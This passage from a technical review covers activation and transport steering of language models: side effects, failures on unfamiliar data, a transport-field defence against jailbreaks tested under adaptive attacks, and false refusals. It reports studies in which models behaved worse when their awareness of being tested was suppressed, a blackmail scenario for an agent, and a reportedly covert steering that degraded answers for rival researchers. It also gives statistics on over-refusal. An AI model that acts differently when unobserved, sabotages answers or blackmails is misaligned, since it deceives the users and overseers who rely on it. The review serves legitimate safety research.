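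A lower m doesn't always change the answer, so the share of answers that got worse may be less than a third. The experiment also covers only one model and no free-form text. Still, it shows that a method with a clear average effect can work against its purpose on many inputs.

Braun and colleagues found fewer such failures when the differences between pairs of activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the difference of means. Checking for both conditions before steering the model can warn of these failures.

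The results probably apply to Mean-AcT, which also adds a difference of means. Braun and colleagues aren't sure that the results extend to more flexible maps. Transport theory doesn't guarantee that steering will work on any particular input, because it matches distributions across groups of inputs. Linear-AcT pairs values by rank, even if the pairing doesn't suit the input a value came from. Even a perfect match of all activations would only make the model behave as it does on the target set, where it may still make mistakes.

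A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), measures both the average effect and the share of inputs that steering shifts in the wrong direction. For toxicity, the equivalent would be the share of prompts whose continuation is harmless without steering but toxic with it. Because sampling can produce both kinds of continuation from the same prompt even without steering, measuring this share would require several continuations per prompt.

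### Side effects on other behaviour

Most papers on transport steering check for damage with perplexity and MMLU. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested a much wider range of behaviour. They applied five steering methods to three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, for example to reduce bias or hallucinations (false or unsupported claims), and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Their measure of side effects is

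E = √( (1/n) Σ_d (y′_d − y_d)² ),

where y_d and y′_d are the scores on dataset d before and after steering, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the area they meant to change. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, E is 10 points, although the average change is zero.

Side effects on reasoning scores were below 2% in every case. Side effects on social behaviour, such as uncritical agreement with the user, and on moral and political judgment exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and were about 5% on the other models. MMLU resembles the reasoning tests, so a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

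The direction of the side effects was also hard to predict. Steering against hallucinations moved political answers to the left on Gemma-2-2B and to the right on Llama-3.1-8B. Across the experiments, political shifts reached 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Steering only when a detector flagged the prompt usually reduced side effects but didn't remove them.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied side effects in more detail in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, testing each at five strengths within a range where the text stayed coherent. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours, and the researchers fitted a line to the scores to calculate how much each behaviour changed across the range.

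Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. Most were small. The median was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions, but the strongest on Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point.

Some pairs of behaviours affected each other in opposite ways. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A common safety check measures the angle between two steering vectors. That angle is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict these opposite effects, and it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues' model of how a shift spreads through later layers did better, correctly predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged.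 That is accurate enough to help decide what to test, but the tests are still needed.

None of these experiments used transport maps, which are meant to keep activations in their usual range. Keeping them there may not reduce side effects much. Ong and colleagues found side effects at strengths where the text was still coherent, so extreme activations probably aren't the main cause. A transport map also carries over every difference between the source and target sets, including unwanted ones. For instance, Linear-AcT's map for "flower" turned a fairy tale into a text about botany.

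Using source and target examples of similar length and detail might avoid some of the side effects, because a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation that Ong and colleagues measured. LinEAS's sparsity penalty might also help, since it leaves most activations unchanged, but this needs testing on more than MMLU.

The audit *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests and increase false refusals of harmless ones. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) argues that the weakening of refusals can be separated from the intended effect and reduced. Anyone who deploys a steering map, even one for tone or style, should therefore repeat the model's safety tests with the map in place.

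### Unfamiliar data

A steering map is fitted to a few dozen or a few thousand examples, but users can enter prompts unlike any of them. Dalili and colleagues fitted several methods on TruthfulQA, then tested the steered models on school mathematics problems and MMLU questions. Several methods that made answers more truthful also made the models much worse at mathematics, especially Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

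Dalili and colleagues prevented most of this damage with a simpler version of the gate in COBRAS, which weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts. They added it to four methods on Llama3.1-8B, including CAA but not Linear-AcT. Accuracy on mathematics and MMLU returned almost to the unsteered level, but the gate lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

But such a gate also leaves unfamiliar harmful requests unsteered. Steering every request doesn't guarantee protection either. For example, influence weighting helped LinEAS much more on prompts from the collection it was fitted on than on RealToxicityPrompts.

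The same problem is more serious with jailbreaks. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the adaptive method AlphaSteer to defend Mistral-7B. They evaluated the model's replies with StrongReject, which scores how harmful and precise they are, with lower scores being safer. When they trained AlphaSteer on one family of attacks, the model's average score on the other five was 32.3%. When they trained it on all six families, the average across the six was 5.9%.

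### A transport field towards refusal

Chen and colleagues' own defence, from May 2026, is meant to work on attacks it has never seen. It trains a small network f that assigns a number to every activation vector h, with high values for activations that lead to refusals. The network is based on another formula for the Wasserstein distance,

W₁ = max_f ( E_refusal[f(h)] − E_other[f(h)] ),

where the maximum is over all functions whose slope never exceeds 1. On a line with all refusals at 3 and all other activations at 0, the function f(h) = h reaches the maximum. The difference is 3, which is exactly the distance between the two groups. Because f rises towards refusals, the defence steers by moving uphill in 20 small steps:

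h_(k+1) = h_k + η∇f(h_k),

where ∇f is the direction in which f rises fastest and η sets the step size.

On its own, this would push every request towards refusal, so Chen and colleagues add a penalty that makes f nearly flat around harmless requests, whose activations then hardly move. Another term makes f steep around activations that stand in for successful jailbreaks. During training, they generate these activations artificially, without using any real jailbreak prompts, search for ones that f corrects poorly, and update f to correct them.

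The method is a looser form of transport than AcT. The slope of f gives a direction, but how far an activation moves depends on the step size and the number of steps, so no setting corresponds to full transport, as λ = 1 does in AcT. The extra terms also make f differ from the function that solves the transport problem.

The table shows the average StrongReject score over six families of attack, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused because they sounded harmful. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training are defences that train the model's weights.

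| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 / 7.4 | 59.7 / 1.7 | 33.3 / 4.6 |
| Transport field | 4.0 / 16.6 | 5.3 / 20.7 | 4.5 / 23.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 5.4 / 24.4 | 5.9 / 25.6 | 4.5 / 25.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 / 49.0 | 5.4 / 83.3 | 5.7 / 35.5 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.1 / 38.4 | 6.7 / 32.3 | 5.8 / 28.3 |

The transport field protected about as well as the best alternative on each model. Its score was below 5% in 10 of the 18 model-attack combinations, and never above 7.1%. These results are the best evidence so far that transport steering can generalise to unseen attacks.

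Transport steering also increases false refusals. Mistral-7B refused 1.7% of the borderline requests without a defence and 20.7% with the transport field. That is still fewer than with any other defence in the table, but the training data included 500 borderline requests from the same benchmark, so the rate may be higher on other kinds of harmless request. Ordinary abilities suffered less, with the largest loss being 4 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems.

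Chen and colleagues also let an attacker optimise prompts against the defended Mistral-7B. The attack's score was 63.3% without the defence and 7.1% with it. The score rose to 12.6% when the attacker optimised against the steered model, and to 15.5% when the attacker could also use f. That is still about three quarters lower than the score without the defence, but more than double the 7.1%. This test covers one model and one type of attack, and people who attack deployed systems can keep trying new ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial activations may not cover every kind of jailbreak.

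The curved field seems to matter less than training against difficult artificial examples. On Mistral-7B, a linear field with the same 20 steps averaged 5.2% over five attack families, compared with 4.9% for the neural network. When Chen and colleagues left out the training against artificial examples on Llama-3-8B, protection improved more slowly and levelled off at a worse score.

### Fine-tuning on the same demands

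Fine-tuning doesn't clearly solve these problems. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training resisted attacks about as well as the transport field but caused more false refusals on all three models. The transport field may have caused fewer partly because its training data included borderline requests. Fine-tuning on similar requests might reduce false refusals too.

Fine-tuning also has side effects. Siu and colleagues cite studies in which training on data unrelated to safety made models more toxic, less fair or generally less safe. Other studies found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to make chat models helpful, increased sycophancy and political bias. A study like Ong and colleagues' that set LoRA and transport maps to change the intended behaviour by the same amount would show which method disturbs other behaviour more.

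Like steering, LoRA can have good average toxicity scores and still fail on individual inputs or unfamiliar data, so it also needs to be evaluated on both.

### One layer of protection

Steering is useful alongside other safeguards because it is quick to set up and easy to adjust. A developer who discovers a new problem in a deployed model can fit a map in seconds with Linear-AcT, or in minutes with LinEAS, and use it while preparing a more thorough fix. The developer can switch the map off if it causes trouble, and can set its strength higher in a product for children than in one for novelists.

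Steering adds less protection to other safeguards when it fails on the same inputs they do. Suppose an input filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and steering fails on 20% of harmful requests overall. If the failures are independent, only 2% of harmful requests get past both. If steering fails on everything the filter misses, 10% get through, the same as with the filter alone. Attackers will look for prompts that defeat both, so the 2% figure is optimistic.

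Steering offers little protection once someone has the weights, because anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the map. Fine-tuning has a limited advantage here, since undoing a fine-tuned safeguard usually takes further training. The problem doesn't arise when people can only use a model through a developer's service, because the developer controls the software.

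A stronger reason not to rely on steering alone is that the evidence comes from small models. The language models in the transport experiments have at most 9 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have about a trillion. Most of the tests also use short continuations, multiple-choice questions or single answers.

### Use by developers and on agents

Developers' own reports mostly describe steering as a tool for testing. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic did this again for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to that model's system card, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the intervention modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions from an operator.

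According to the blog post *Fable 5's Silent Sabotage* (omkarchebale, 2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 described steering vectors that made the model's answers worse for researchers building competing AI systems. Anthropic reportedly reversed the policy within 48 hours. The post is a blogger's summary of the card, so it is weak evidence for the details. The concern it raises is still real, because steering can make a deployed model's answers worse without any visible sign, unlike a refusal.

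Methods that read activations are more mature than methods that change them. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use classifiers on activations to detect jailbreaks in deployed systems. These classifiers don't change the activations, so they avoid the side effects of steering.

Researchers have also tried steering agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach in a scenario where an agent could commit blackmail. gentic.news reports that vectors used as controls changed the agent's behaviour as much as vectors designed to affect its awareness of being tested. Ong and colleagues measured only tiny effects from random directions, perhaps because the control vectors or the tasks were different. An experiment that steers an agent therefore needs several controls before anyone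 can attribute a change to the intended concept.

These experiments used steering vectors, not fitted transport maps. The published results for AcT, LinEAS and the transport field are on short tasks, which are a poor guide to long ones. An agent may read program code, web pages and error messages, all unlike the sentences used to fit a map, and each steered action affects what it reads next. Even if steering fails on only 1% of steps, a task with 200 steps has an 87% chance of at least one failure, assuming the failures are independent.
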